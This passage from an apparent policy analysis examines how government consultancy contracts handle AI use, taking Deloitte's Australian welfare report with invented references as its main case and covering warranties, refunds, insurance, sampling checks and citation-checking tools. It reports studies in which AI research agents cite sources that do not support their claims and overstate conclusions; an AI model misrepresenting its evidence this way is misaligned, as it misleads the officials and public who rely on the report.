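A modern office would struggle to obey the total ban on AI in the panel forms, even though a ban seems simpler than an approval process. The forms define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or recommendations. Taken literally, this covers chatbots, but also word processors that suggest the end of a sentence, email programs that filter spam, and search engines that rank their results. A consultant could therefore breach the ban without meaning to.

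The Department of Finance's *Professional Contracting Services* (2026), a request form for the People Panel, has a narrower heading, "Use of generative Artificial Intelligence Systems". But its definition is as broad as before, and an agency that refuses consent still forbids "any AI Systems". A ban on generative AI alone would not cover spam filters, but it would still be awkward to apply, because software companies now build text generators into word processors and meeting software, and may add them in an update halfway through a contract.

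If every firm breaks a ban in small ways, officials will ignore most breaches and enforce the rule only when they are already unhappy with the report. Careful firms may refuse to sign, or spend money disabling harmless features, while less careful ones sign and carry on. The Department of Finance therefore reasonably warns that excluding AI could increase a project's time and cost, though it does not estimate by how much.

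A ban makes more sense when it is tied to a particular danger. A department could forbid a contractor's staff to enter benefit claimants' records into any AI system the department doesn't control, and enforce this by having them work on the department's computers. It could also forbid the use of generative AI to find or complete references, while still allowing spelling correction. An analyst can understand and remember either rule.

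### Deloitte's three uses of AI under the clauses

The employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024, nearly three months before the Digital Transformation Agency published the model clauses. But the department and Deloitte amended the order on 10 June 2025, eight days before the date on the first deliverable, so the department could have asked for the clauses then. It apparently did not get an approval clause, because it cited no contract term on AI use in its September letter asking for a refund.

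If the order had included clauses 1.1 to 1.3, Deloitte would have had the following duties for its three uses of AI. The model clauses do not prescribe a method of checking, so the table lists checks that would have suited each task.

| Task | Approval (1.1) | Checks on the output (1.2) | Records (1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the penalty system's code | Required, and Deloitte had the department's agreement | Compare the tools' findings with the code itself | The tools, the code they processed and the department's systems they interacted with |
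| Summarising the Amato case | Required, but Deloitte did not ask | Compare each quotation and paragraph number with the judge's orders | Which tool staff used, the summary they entered and the shorter one it produced |
| Completing and formatting citations | Required, but Deloitte did not ask | Look up every reference | Which tool staff used, the source list and draft citations they entered, and the completed versions |

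Clause 1.1 would have changed the department's legal position more than it would have changed the report. The department could have complained that Deloitte had breached the contract, not only its own policy. But Deloitte's staff already had that policy, training in AI use and a working arrangement for getting the client's approval, and they still used AI on the citations without asking. People who think of a task as formatting may not realise that they need permission to use AI for it.

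If Deloitte had asked for permission to format citations with AI, the department might well have agreed, since the task sounds harmless. Asking would have helped only if an official had attached a condition, such as checking every completed reference against a library catalogue.

The effect of clause 1.2 is harder to judge. Deloitte could argue that its staff's review, though it missed some errors, was the quality check the clause required. The department could answer that the checks were meant to make the output accurate, and that a review that missed a non-existent book cited in six footnotes had plainly failed. The department has the better argument, but a clause requiring staff to open every cited source would have left much less room for dispute.

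Clause 1.3 would have been the most useful once the errors were public. When the department queried the references on 22 August, it could have used the clause's right to records to request a list of every AI system used on the report and what each one had done. Deloitte would then have had to disclose the AI work on the citations or answer a contractual request falsely.

However, this right might already have expired. Mallesons reads the duty to hand over records as lasting only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the services, and Deloitte had dated its Final Report seven weeks earlier. The panel's newer order form does not say when the duty ends or whether it continues after the contract. A buyer can remove the doubt by requiring the firm to keep the records, and produce them on request, for a fixed period after the final payment.

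## What does the contractor promise, and what can the government recover?

Consultants usually promise to work carefully, not to deliver a report without errors. If the work is defective, the government can normally make the firm correct it and sometimes get part of the price back. It can recover other losses only if it can prove them, and often only up to a cap. These rules are the same when the firm uses AI, so a government that wants a promise that the cited sources exist has to write one into the contract.

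### Care and accuracy

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill, even if the contract does not mention it. The Department of Finance's head agreement for the Australian consultancy panel requires "due skill and care", and adds that the firm must work to the best of its knowledge and ability. These are promises about conduct, so to prove a breach, the client has to show that a competent consultant would have worked differently.

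A warranty of accuracy is a promise about the finished document, so the client only has to show that the document is wrong. Suppose two people check all 200 references in a grants review and both overlook a wrong year. The firm has probably taken reasonable care, but it has broken a warranty that every reference is correct. The difference between a warranty and a duty of reasonable care matters less for an invented book, because looking up a title takes minutes and a competent consultant would have done it before citing the book in six footnotes.

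The panel's head agreement has a clause headed "Service Provider's warranties", but none of the warranties concerns the accuracy of a report. The firm promises, for example, that it is financially viable, has the licences it needs and is not on the government's list for freezing terrorist assets. If an agency orders a report on these terms without adding a warranty of accuracy, and the report contains errors, the agency will have to argue about whether the firm took enough care.

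Using AI does not lower the standard of care. *Silent AI*, an insurance briefing by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that professionals remain responsible for their final output however much of it AI generated, and that they may be liable for supervising the AI badly. Using AI may even make a mistake harder to excuse. Language models are well known for inventing references, so a competent consultant who uses one knows to look for them.

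The Australian government promised a clause on responsibility in its AI plan. According to the Oberon Review, contractors would remain fully responsible "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". The clause was due in early 2026, but Wilson (2026) still called the ClauseBank requirements "forthcoming" on 11 May in *Protecting Your Data When Consultants Use AI*.

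Such a clause stops a firm from blaming its software, but it does not turn a duty of care into a warranty of accuracy. A firm that promised only to work carefully is not responsible for errors that occur despite that care.

### Two warranties

An agency that wants more can ask the firm for a promise about its process or about the result:

- **Process:** A qualified person checked everything that AI produced for this report before the firm delivered it.
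- **Result:** Every source cited in this report exists and supports the statement for which the report cites it.

Three of Deloitte's errors show how differently these would work.

| Error | Process warranty | Result warranty |
|---|---|---|
| A book that does not exist (Australia) | Breached if AI supplied the title and nobody checked it; open to dispute if somebody checked and missed it | Breached |
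| A real article, allegedly cited against its author's view (Australia) | Probably not breached if staff chose the article themselves | Breached unless the article supports the point |
| Jobs counted twice (Wellington) | Breached only if AI did the counting and nobody checked it | Probably not breached, because no source is false |

Under a process warranty, Deloitte and the employment department would have had to argue about whether a review that missed an invented book was good enough, just as they would under the model clause on quality checks. A search of library catalogues would practically settle the dispute under a result warranty, regardless of whether a person or a chatbot had invented the book.

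Terry Carney's article is real, so a promise that every source exists would not cover a dispute about what it supports. Deloitte's defence was that modular software was compatible with Carney's concerns. That might be enough against a complaint about carelessness, but under the result warranty the firm would have to show that the article supports modular software. People will sometimes disagree about what an article supports, but the contract can reduce such disputes by requiring the firm to identify the supporting passage on request.

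Neither warranty works well for Wellington, where Deloitte made the mistake in its own calculation. A government buying a cost study needs another promise, for instance that every figure follows from the data and method described in the report. That should cover the double counting and the wrong monthly averages in the Australian review. It would not cover the three-year-old staffing data, because a correct calculation from poor data still follows from the data. The duty of care suits that problem better, because choosing data is a matter of judgement.

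HWL Ebsworth's sample terms are broader. The supplier promises human review before delivery and a deliverable free from "material inaccuracies, misleading content, or fabricated sources", regardless of how they arose. This promise could cover all three errors, but suppliers would find it hard to price because a long report contains thousands of statements that somebody could later call inaccurate.

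The narrower result warranty is easier to price. Suppose a report has 140 references, an analyst costs the firm A$200 an hour, and it takes 40 minutes to confirm that a source exists and find the supporting passage. Checking every reference would take about 93 hours and cost A$18,700, or 4% of a A$440,000 contract. If AI handled half the references, the process warranty would require only half as much checking. A careful firm already does much of this checking, so the extra cost should be lower in both cases.

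The firm also takes on more risk with a result warranty, because it is liable even for an honest mistake. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers losses caused by poor professional work, often excludes promises that go beyond the ordinary duty of care. A fair warranty would not cover sources the agency supplied and would let the firm fix an isolated mistake before it owes any money.

The process warranty is cheaper for the firm but harder for the government to enforce, because the evidence is in the firm's records. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services (2025) has a clause requiring contractors to produce "audit trails, logs, or hashes" of their generative AI's inputs and outputs. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.) These records show what a chatbot wrote but not whether anyone checked the sources it cited, so the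 agency would also need the checker's notes. Officials can prove a breach of the result warranty with only the report and access to the literature.

A result warranty is the better choice for a report with footnotes, which officials can check. A process warranty is more useful when they cannot easily test the result, as with a summary of 300 confidential interviews.

Whichever warranty the agency chooses, the contract should state that the warranty overrides any disclaimer in the report, such as the one about academic literature in Deloitte's corrected Statement of Assurance. A disclaimer in a deliverable probably cannot change the contract, because the panel's terms list the documents that form it. But a firm could use the disclaimer to argue that the agency should not have relied on the text.

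### Correction, price reductions and termination

American federal contracts have the clearest remedies. The standard clause for fixed-price services is *52.246-4 Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price*, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. It lets the government require the contractor to redo defective work at no extra charge. If redoing the work cannot fix the defect, the government may reduce the price to reflect the lower value and require the contractor to take steps to prevent a repeat. If the contractor does not act promptly, the government may have the work done elsewhere at the contractor's expense or terminate the contract for default.

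A firm can usually correct a false footnote by replacing it or removing the claim it supports. A price reduction makes more sense when a new version cannot undo the harm, for example when a minister has already used the wrong figures in a budget.

SamSearch's *FAR 52.246-20 Warranty of Services* summarises another American clause, which applies after the government has accepted the work. The contractor warrants that, at acceptance, the services were free from defects in workmanship and met the contract's requirements. The official in charge of the contract sets a period for reporting defects and can then require the contractor to correct them.

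The length of that period matters a great deal for invented sources. In Australia, the newspaper sent its list of suspect references 49 days after the date on the Final Report. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the investigation came about six months after the plan's release. Thirty days from delivery would have been too short in both cases, while a year would have covered both.

On some American contracts, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. According to SamSearch, a contractor on these terms may have to redo defective work for no extra fee. But because costs are separate from the fee, the government may still have to pay the wages of the people who redo the work.

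The British Act of 1982 gives a government department no similar list of remedies. A later law lets consumers demand repeat performance or a price reduction, but a department is not a consumer. The department has to rely on remedies written into the contract or on general contract law, which allows it to claim damages for its losses and to terminate after a serious breach.

One British government order form on Find a Tender includes service credits (price reductions for missed performance targets) of up to 10% of each quarter's charges. The form estimates first-year charges at £7 million, so the government could deduct at most £175,000 in an average quarter. A "critical" failure requires three missed targets in a quarter, or the same missed target in three successive quarters. These terms suit a help desk that answers thousands of calls, but a single report with invented sources would probably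 count as one missed target, and only if a target covered accuracy.

The Australian panel's head agreement requires the firm to correct its errors, but the clause does not specify who pays. Other clauses require the firm to replace staff and help with inquiries "at no additional cost". The omission hardly matters for a fixed-price job, but on an hourly contract that has not reached its maximum price, a firm might try to bill for correcting its own errors. An agency can prevent this by adding "at no additional cost" to the correction requirement in its order.

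An Australian agency may terminate an order immediately if it considers that a failure cannot be remedied. Otherwise it must first give the firm a reasonable time to fix the problem. Termination is not much use against false references, which tend to be discovered after the firm has finished and the agency has paid. The head agreement's clauses on fees, liability and termination give the agency no specific right to reduce the price for poor work, so an agency that wants money back has to negotiate or claim damages.

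Damages are meant to put the client where it would have been if the firm had kept its promise. For a faulty report, they might cover the cost of checking the references and hiring another firm to redo a chapter. The panel's terms generally exclude larger and less direct losses, including lost goodwill and "anticipated savings". If Wellington had bought its staffing review on those terms, it probably could not have claimed for promised savings that didn't appear.

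The firm also owes less if the agency contributed to the loss. An agency that publishes a report without checking any of it may therefore recover only part of the resulting cost.

### Liability caps

A liability cap limits what the firm owes, no matter how large the client's loss is. If a wrong figure leads a department to waste A$30 million and the cap is A$10 million, the department bears at least A$20 million of the loss.

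Many contracts tie the liability cap to the fees. HWL Ebsworth argues that such caps need rethinking because they rest on the assumption that the possible loss is roughly in line with the contract's value. That assumption was always doubtful for advice, since a report can inform a decision involving far more money than its fee. AI could make the mismatch worse. If it halves the price of a report, a cap equal to the fee also halves, but the decision involves as much money as before.

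In Australia, professional standards schemes under state or territory law also cap the liability of members of professional bodies, such as accountants. Deloitte belongs to one, and its letters to the employment department included a notice that such a scheme limits its liability.

Under the panel's head agreement, this limit applies to firms that belong to a scheme. Other firms have the same limit as the accountants' scheme in the Australian Capital Territory unless the order sets a different one, so an agency can negotiate a higher limit with them. For a member firm, the order's limit applies only to types of liability that the scheme does not cover.

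The head agreement's caps have exceptions, including fraud, breaches of confidentiality and breaches of any law. A careless mistake in a footnote is unlikely to fall under any of them. The cap does not appear to have affected Deloitte's repayment, because Rishniw asked only for the last instalment and did not calculate any further loss.

### Insurance that excludes AI

A government can recover only as much in damages as the firm can pay, which for a small consultancy may depend on its insurance. The Australian panel requires firms to carry professional indemnity insurance of at least A$2 million per occurrence and A$10 million in total, unless the order sets other amounts. Firms must keep this insurance during the contract and for three years after it ends.

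Some insurers have recently begun to exclude losses caused by AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI this year. Carrier Management (2026) describes three versions, which apply to general liability policies and exclude bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" such as libel. These are the most widely available exclusions, but they are not the most important ones for consultants, because a false footnote in a grants review normally causes none of these harms.

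In 2025, the American insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, the American counterpart of professional indemnity. According to Carrier Management, it excludes claims over content created with AI and over a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from a third party. A consultancy with this exclusion in its policy might have no cover for invented references, whether they came from its own chatbot or a subcontractor's chapter.

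Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) found that insurers had started adding exclusions and lower limits for AI losses to professional indemnity policies. It is not yet clear how common these will become. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but that some might charge extra to cover the risk because broad exclusions make their policies less attractive.

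Many older insurance policies do not mention AI. Sparke Helmore thinks broadly worded ones may cover AI-assisted errors, but expects insurers and their customers to argue about it.

The panel's insurance clause sets the amount of cover but doesn't require it to include AI-assisted work, so a firm could comply with an A$2 million policy that would pay nothing for an invented source. An agency can require suitable cover in its order, and should ask to see any AI exclusion before signing. The firm may add the cost of extra insurance to its quote, so requiring it makes more sense for a small consultancy than for Deloitte, which could easily repay the price of one report.

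### Was Deloitte's repayment enough?

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or 22% of the contract's original value, and kept about A$342,000.

Rishniw's argument that the last instalment had been for a report of professional quality was a practical way to settle the matter, because the department did not have to prove a loss or price each error. The department also received a corrected report. Under the American inspection clause, an agency in its position might have received only the correction, because the price reduction is for defects that redoing the work cannot fix.

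But the size of the refund depended on the payment schedule, not on the harm. By the same argument, the refund would have been A$44,000 if the last instalment had been 10% of the price, and A$220,000 if it had been half. Deloitte had also cited some of the same non-existent sources in the June Statement of Assurance, a separate deliverable. If an earlier instalment had paid for the Statement, the department had a similar reason to ask for that money back.

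Senator Barbara Pocock demanded a full refund. In the Australian Greens' press release, she argued that governments hire consultants for expertise that governments lack, and that Deloitte's work would have failed a first-year university assessment. She complained that the government had to rely on whistleblowers and the media to uncover this conduct.

Pocock was right that the errors damaged more than a few footnotes. The department had paid for independent assurance, which is valuable only if people can trust it, and an invented quotation from a judge makes the rest of the report harder to trust. But the department kept the report, published the corrected version and maintained that its substance had not changed, so it could hardly claim that the report was worthless. Deloitte had also done the code analysis, which nobody has shown to be wrong.

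A better argument for a larger refund is that a small one gives firms little reason to check their work. Suppose a firm expects someone to catch one in every 20 reports with invented sources. A refund of A$97,587 would cost it about A$4,900 per faulty report on average, much less than the A$18,700 for checking references in the example above. Even a full refund would average only A$22,000. These figures leave out the damage to the firm's reputation, which was probably worse for Deloitte than the refund.

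Contract damages are supposed to compensate the agency, not punish the contractor. An agency that wants a stronger deterrent should agree on one with the contractor before the work starts, such as a fixed reduction in price for each invented source. The amount has to be reasonable, because courts may refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the agency's interest in accurate work.

Based on public information, A$97,587 was defensible as a quick settlement but probably too low. The department could have made a good case for recovering the instalments for both deliverables, plus the cost of its own audit of the references. That claim would have been easier to justify than a full refund.

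### Holding back money until someone verifies the references

The employment department had already paid, so it had to show that the work was unsound and ask for its money back. With a holdback, an agency keeps part of the price until someone has verified the references, and the firm has to show that its work is sound to get the rest. A holdback of nearly A$100,000 would also give a firm good reason to check its footnotes before delivery.

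Australian agencies can do this under the existing panel terms by making verification a condition of the last milestone. If the firm borrows at 8% a year, waiting 60 days for A$97,587 would cost it about A$1,300, or 0.3% of the contract. A small firm that needs the money for wages may find the wait harder, so the contract should set a deadline for the agency to identify a problem or pay.

A holdback does little good if nobody checks the work carefully. If the employment department had counted its official's list of broken links and page-numbering errors as verification, it would have released the money before learning about the invented books from a newspaper.

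A 60-day holdback would have helped in that case even without a better check, because the newspaper's questions arrived on day 49, but not in Newfoundland and Labrador, where the errors took months to emerge. In Wellington, a holdback tied only to references would have been paid out despite the double-counted jobs. For work like that, the final payment should also depend on someone checking the main figures against the client's own records.

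### Who gets the savings from AI?

If AI reduces the work needed for a report, the pricing method affects whether the government pays less. Suppose a report would take 1,000 hours at A$300 an hour, and AI cuts that to 800 hours. On an hourly contract, the price should fall from A$300,000 to A$240,000. If the price was already fixed at A$300,000, the firm keeps the A$60,000 saving. The government gets some of that saving only if firms expect it when they bid and competition forces them to bid less.

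Under an hourly contract, the firm loses revenue for every hour it saves, so it has less reason to use AI efficiently, and the client cannot easily tell how many hours the work needed. A fixed price rewards efficiency, but it also rewards skipping checks, because the 93 hours spent verifying references would come out of the firm's profit instead of being billed to the client. A result warranty and a holdback are therefore especially useful with fixed prices.

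The Australian panel's hourly rates are unlikely to fall automatically as AI improves. The Department of Finance sets maximum rates, and firms can apply each year for an increase no larger than the rise in a private-sector wage index, but rates are not reduced when staff get more done per hour. Agencies can negotiate lower rates or a fixed price, and the department suggests doing so particularly for larger jobs.

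An agency could also ask each bidder for two prices, one with AI and one without, both including the cost of verifying the references. The difference would show how much excluding AI adds to the cost. If a bidder quotes the same price for both, the agency would save no money by allowing AI, and should ask what else it would gain.

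## Can checks at delivery catch invented sources?

Checks at delivery can catch nearly all invented sources if somebody looks up every reference. Even checking a small random sample of references would probably have exposed the invented ones in Deloitte's Final Report for the Australian employment department. An official went through the footnotes on 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, but reported only broken links and missing page numbers.

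### The link check and the later audit

The official's email, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, listed 12 "initial formatting issues", nine of them about links and three about page numbers. It gave the department until the end of the next day to send feedback. Deloitte would then have a day to deal with edits and formatting and remove the "DRAFT" watermark.

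The broken links were in 11 footnotes. When the department audited the references after the newspaper's enquiry in August, it marked every source behind those links as accurate. The sources it could not find had no web addresses, so the link check flagged real sources and missed the invented ones.

In the audit, officials listed each reference with a finding and usually a note or a working link. They made 140 entries for the Final Report, marking 94 as accurate and 46 as "Review required". For 23 of those 46, they wrote that they could not find the source or that it did not exist. These 23 entries refer to 16 sources, because Deloitte cited one of Crawford's non-existent books six times and the false title of Carney's article three times. For the shorter Statement of Assurance, officials marked 32 of 45 entries as accurate and 13 for review, including four sources they could not find.

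One of the missing sources was a 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". The auditors noted that there is a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. They also could not find a paper on planning software releases, a policy brief on welfare conditions and an article on Swedish welfare policy. Most of the other entries marked for review had smaller faults. For example, Deloitte had attributed a Senate report to the wrong committee and cited an Ombudsman's report as No 3 of 2017 instead of No 2.

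The auditors made mistakes too. They marked "No 3" as wrong in three footnotes and accurate in two others. They also accepted two references to the same article by Carney, although one placed it in the Monash University Law Review and the other in the UNSW Law Journal Forum. Anyone checking 185 entries will get tired, so an agency should write down beforehand what counts as an error and have a second person repeat a few of the checks.

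### Existence, support and reasoning

The audit mostly tested whether sources existed. A reader relying on a report also needs to know whether the sources support its claims and whether its conclusions follow. These checks require different people and very different amounts of time. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Check | Question | Who can do it | Tools | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a source with this author, title and date? | Any careful official | Library catalogues, legal and academic databases, citation checkers | 5 minutes per reference |
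| Support | Does the source say what the report claims? | Someone who can understand the source | The full text, ideally with the passage marked | 10 minutes if the passage is marked, up to 40 if not |
| Reasoning | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | A subject expert, or an official who knows the programme | The data, the calculations and the agency's own records | Hours or days per chapter |

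The books attributed to Crawford do not exist, so they fail the existence check. Carney's article passes that check under its correct title, but whether it supports modular software is debatable. Deloitte's monthly average of suspended payments fails the reasoning check because Deloitte divided a real quarterly total by four instead of three.

Even experts who read a report closely can miss invented sources if they don't look them up. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL, a conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers that its reviewers had already accepted. Those reviewers knew the field but presumably spent their time on the arguments.

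### How many references to check

An agency short of time may want to check only a random sample. If K of a report's N references are false and officials check n of them, the chance that they miss every false one is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that contain only good references, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. The table gives the results for a report with 140 references.

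| False references | Chance of missing all of them if officials check 10 | If they check 20 | If they check 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 86% | 37% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | 5% |
| 14 | 34% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 23 | 16% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The last row matches the number of entries in the Final Report that the auditors could not find or called non-existent. Ten lookups at five minutes each would have taken less than an hour and had an 84% chance of finding at least one of them. The department could have discovered the problem this way without software or an expert in welfare law.

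Sampling is much less effective when a report has only a few false references. If three of the 140 are false, officials have to check 88 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, so they might as well check all of them. Even if a sample of 20 contains no false references, the report could still plausibly contain as many as 18.

Officials should therefore look up every source when a single invented one would do serious damage, as in a report on whether a welfare system is lawful. At five minutes each, 140 lookups take less than 12 hours. Sampling makes more sense for the slower support check, which tests whether the firm did its own checking properly. If the firm says it compared every source with the text, even a few failures in a sample of 20 make that hard to believe.

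### How often current models invent references

The rate of false references depends heavily on the model, what it cites and whether it can search. Among the ten models that Naser tested without search, the share of references that did not match a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, also without search. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time.

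The newest models are far better at citing legislation. In *NitiBench+*, a test on Thai law published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited from memory, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. These models would be very unlikely to cite non-existent sections of the social security Act, as Deloitte's report did. But a country has a limited number of laws, which lawyers cite constantly, so the results may not apply to citations of more obscure sources, such as an evaluation of a grants programme.

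Giving a model real sources reduces invention too. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that when models chose references from a set of papers they had been shown, at most 1.2% of their citations matched none of those papers. Searching the open web is less reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with search, all now old. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited no longer worked and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary search.

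If each of a report's 140 references has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, about three in four such reports will contain at least one invented reference. Checking that every reference exists becomes more necessary as models improve, because a sample is likely to miss the one or two invented references that remain.

AI models also often cite real sources with wrong details. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that models from mid-2025 had supplied for literature reviews. Few were invented, but 408 were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as an author or a year.

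For models with search, a bigger problem is that the cited source may not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for PricewaterhouseCoopers, a large consulting firm. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to it. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17%.

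These figures may be too harsh, because an AI model judged the support and counted uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Still, an official who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has learned little about whether the claim is true.

Newer systems also overstate what their sources show. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had one AI agent search a report's cited sources for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search them for evidence against it. A third model then judged whether the conclusion was too strong. It found material overstatement in about a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and nine in ten of those by Gemini Deep Research. A consultant could paste in such a conclusion and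 still pass a check that only confirms the cited sources exist.

### Software that checks citations

Citation checkers automate the lookup. Shmatko and Esau describe a typical design in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*. GPTZero sells the tool, along with software for detecting AI-written text. The checker extracts each citation and searches for it in GPTZero's own database, in outside databases of publications and on the web. It then compares the title, authors, publisher, date, web address and digital identifier with the closest sources it finds. If the title or authors clearly don't match, the tool calls the citation fake.

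In GPTZero's own tests, its tool caught 49 of 52 fake citations and wrongly flagged 2 of 419 real ones. These results are good but fall short of the company's advertising, which says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The real citations came from academic papers, which are easier to find in databases than a department's web pages or interview records.

Independent tests of other such products have found worse results. Badalova and Mayr tried five research tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong details and sources that nobody could verify.

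| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

For a government, missing an invented source is much worse than a false alarm, which takes an official a few minutes to check. RefChecker would therefore be more useful than HalluCiteChecker, although it raises more false alarms. If 10 of a report's 140 references were false, RefChecker would flag nearly all of them and about 66 good ones, at the rates in this test. Officials would look up about 76 references instead of 140, saving almost half the work.

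Invented sources are hardest to catch when they closely resemble a real work. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that one tool caught 94 of 100 known fakes, mainly because the listed authors did not match any real paper. Each of the six it missed resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. The false title given for Carney's article is a similar case, since the author, journal and issue are all real.

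GPTZero's tool accepted that title for a different reason. Shmatko, Esau and Cui ran the tool on the original Final Report after the scandal and describe the results in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*. It flagged 20 citations as probable fakes, all of which the department's auditors had also marked for review. But it accepted Carney's false title because it found it in a government document about Deloitte's errors. A web search can find an invented reference once somebody has published it, even to correct it. The tool also accepted the reference to the Amato case, which carried the number of an unrelated case.

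That test cannot show how well the tool would have worked before delivery, when no such documents existed. Still, several of the fakes the tool flagged were so easy to find by hand that any decent checker should have caught them in July.

Rao and colleagues offer a simpler tool, a free program that tests each web address and looks for an archived copy if the address is dead. When three AI models used it to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, so a person has to open those. The program would have detected none of the missing sources, and it becomes useful for consultants' reports only if the contract requires a link for each source.

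### KPMG's withdrawn report

KPMG, another large consulting firm, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report was not work for a government, but it shows why checks should test separately whether sources exist and whether they support the claims made. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 citations and found that only five cited real sources accurately. Another 28 led to real sources but had paraphrased titles or wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding errors, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* notes that the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies.

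GPTZero also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with altered details. An official who checked only titles and authors would have rejected many useful sources and accepted some that did not support the text.

KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company in a passage about AI agents that recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the press release does not mention AI. In a passage about an Austrian electricity company, KPMG described AI agents managing household appliances, but the closest source was about the company's investment in a Swedish start-up with a product for commercial and industrial customers.

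According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the firm withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue or misleading. These organisations could see the mistakes without looking at a footnote. A government can use the same check before publication by sending each passage to the organisation it describes, which takes little more than an email.

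GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool and did not verify the results. The repeated paraphrasing of titles fits that explanation, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* still describes the hallucinated citations as alleged. An agency that received such a report would not need to establish how the errors arose, because it could reject the citations as untraceable or unsupported.

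### A short acceptance test

An agency could put the following terms in the statement of work for a report with footnotes:

1. With the report, the contractor delivers a source file. For every citation, the file gives the full reference, a working link or a copy, the page or paragraph relied on, and the statement it supports.
2. A senior member of the contractor's staff signs a statement that named people opened every source and compared it with the report. The statement lists any source they could not check.
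3. Within ten working days, the agency looks up every source. It also compares the report with the sources behind each recommendation, every quotation from a law or court, and 20 other citations that it draws at random after delivery.
4. If the agency cannot find a source, the contractor has three working days to produce it.
5. The agency rejects the report if a source does not exist, a quotation is materially wrong, the cited sources do not support a recommendation, or two or more of the 20 random citations do not support their statements. The contractor corrects minor slips, such as a wrong date, without a rejection.
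6. After a rejection, the contractor checks every citation again at its own cost and delivers a new source file and statement. The agency then draws a new sample.
7. Acceptance does not reduce the agency's rights over errors that it discovers later.

The source file would probably prevent more errors than the agency's own checks. An analyst who cites a book without having seen it cannot supply a copy with the passage marked, and would have to notice the problem before delivery. A careful researcher already has most of the file's contents in notes. For confidential interviews, the file can give a record number, and an official can inspect the record at the firm's office.

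A statement that names the people who opened the sources is easier to test than a signature alone, because the agency can ask those people for their notes. On 27 August, the Australian department's deputy secretary asked Deloitte for a "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be verified, but the press later found new citation errors in it.

Giving the firm three days to produce a source protects it from an official's bad search. For example, the auditors could not open a 2011 paper on job services, but GPTZero's expert found that it existed under a different year and publisher. Without that time, the agency might reject a report over a real source that is hard to get.

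The check of 20 random citations allows one failure because people can reasonably disagree about what a source supports. A report would fail this check about 26% of the time if 5% of its citations did not support their statements, and 93% of the time if 20% did not. The best model in Onweller and colleagues' test left 23% of facts unsupported, so a consultant who delivered unedited output of that quality would fail about 96% of the time.

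Rejecting a whole report at delivery over one invented source only sends the work back for checking. The invented source is good evidence that the signed statement is false, so the agency has no reason to trust the other 139 references until the firm has checked them again. Incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a consultant's report, just as they do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, a point NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made in a statement to Fortune (2026).

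Wellington's staffing review might have passed this test, because its known errors were in the calculations. For a cost study, the agency should also compare the main figures with its own records, such as the payroll.

### Would the government be paying twice?

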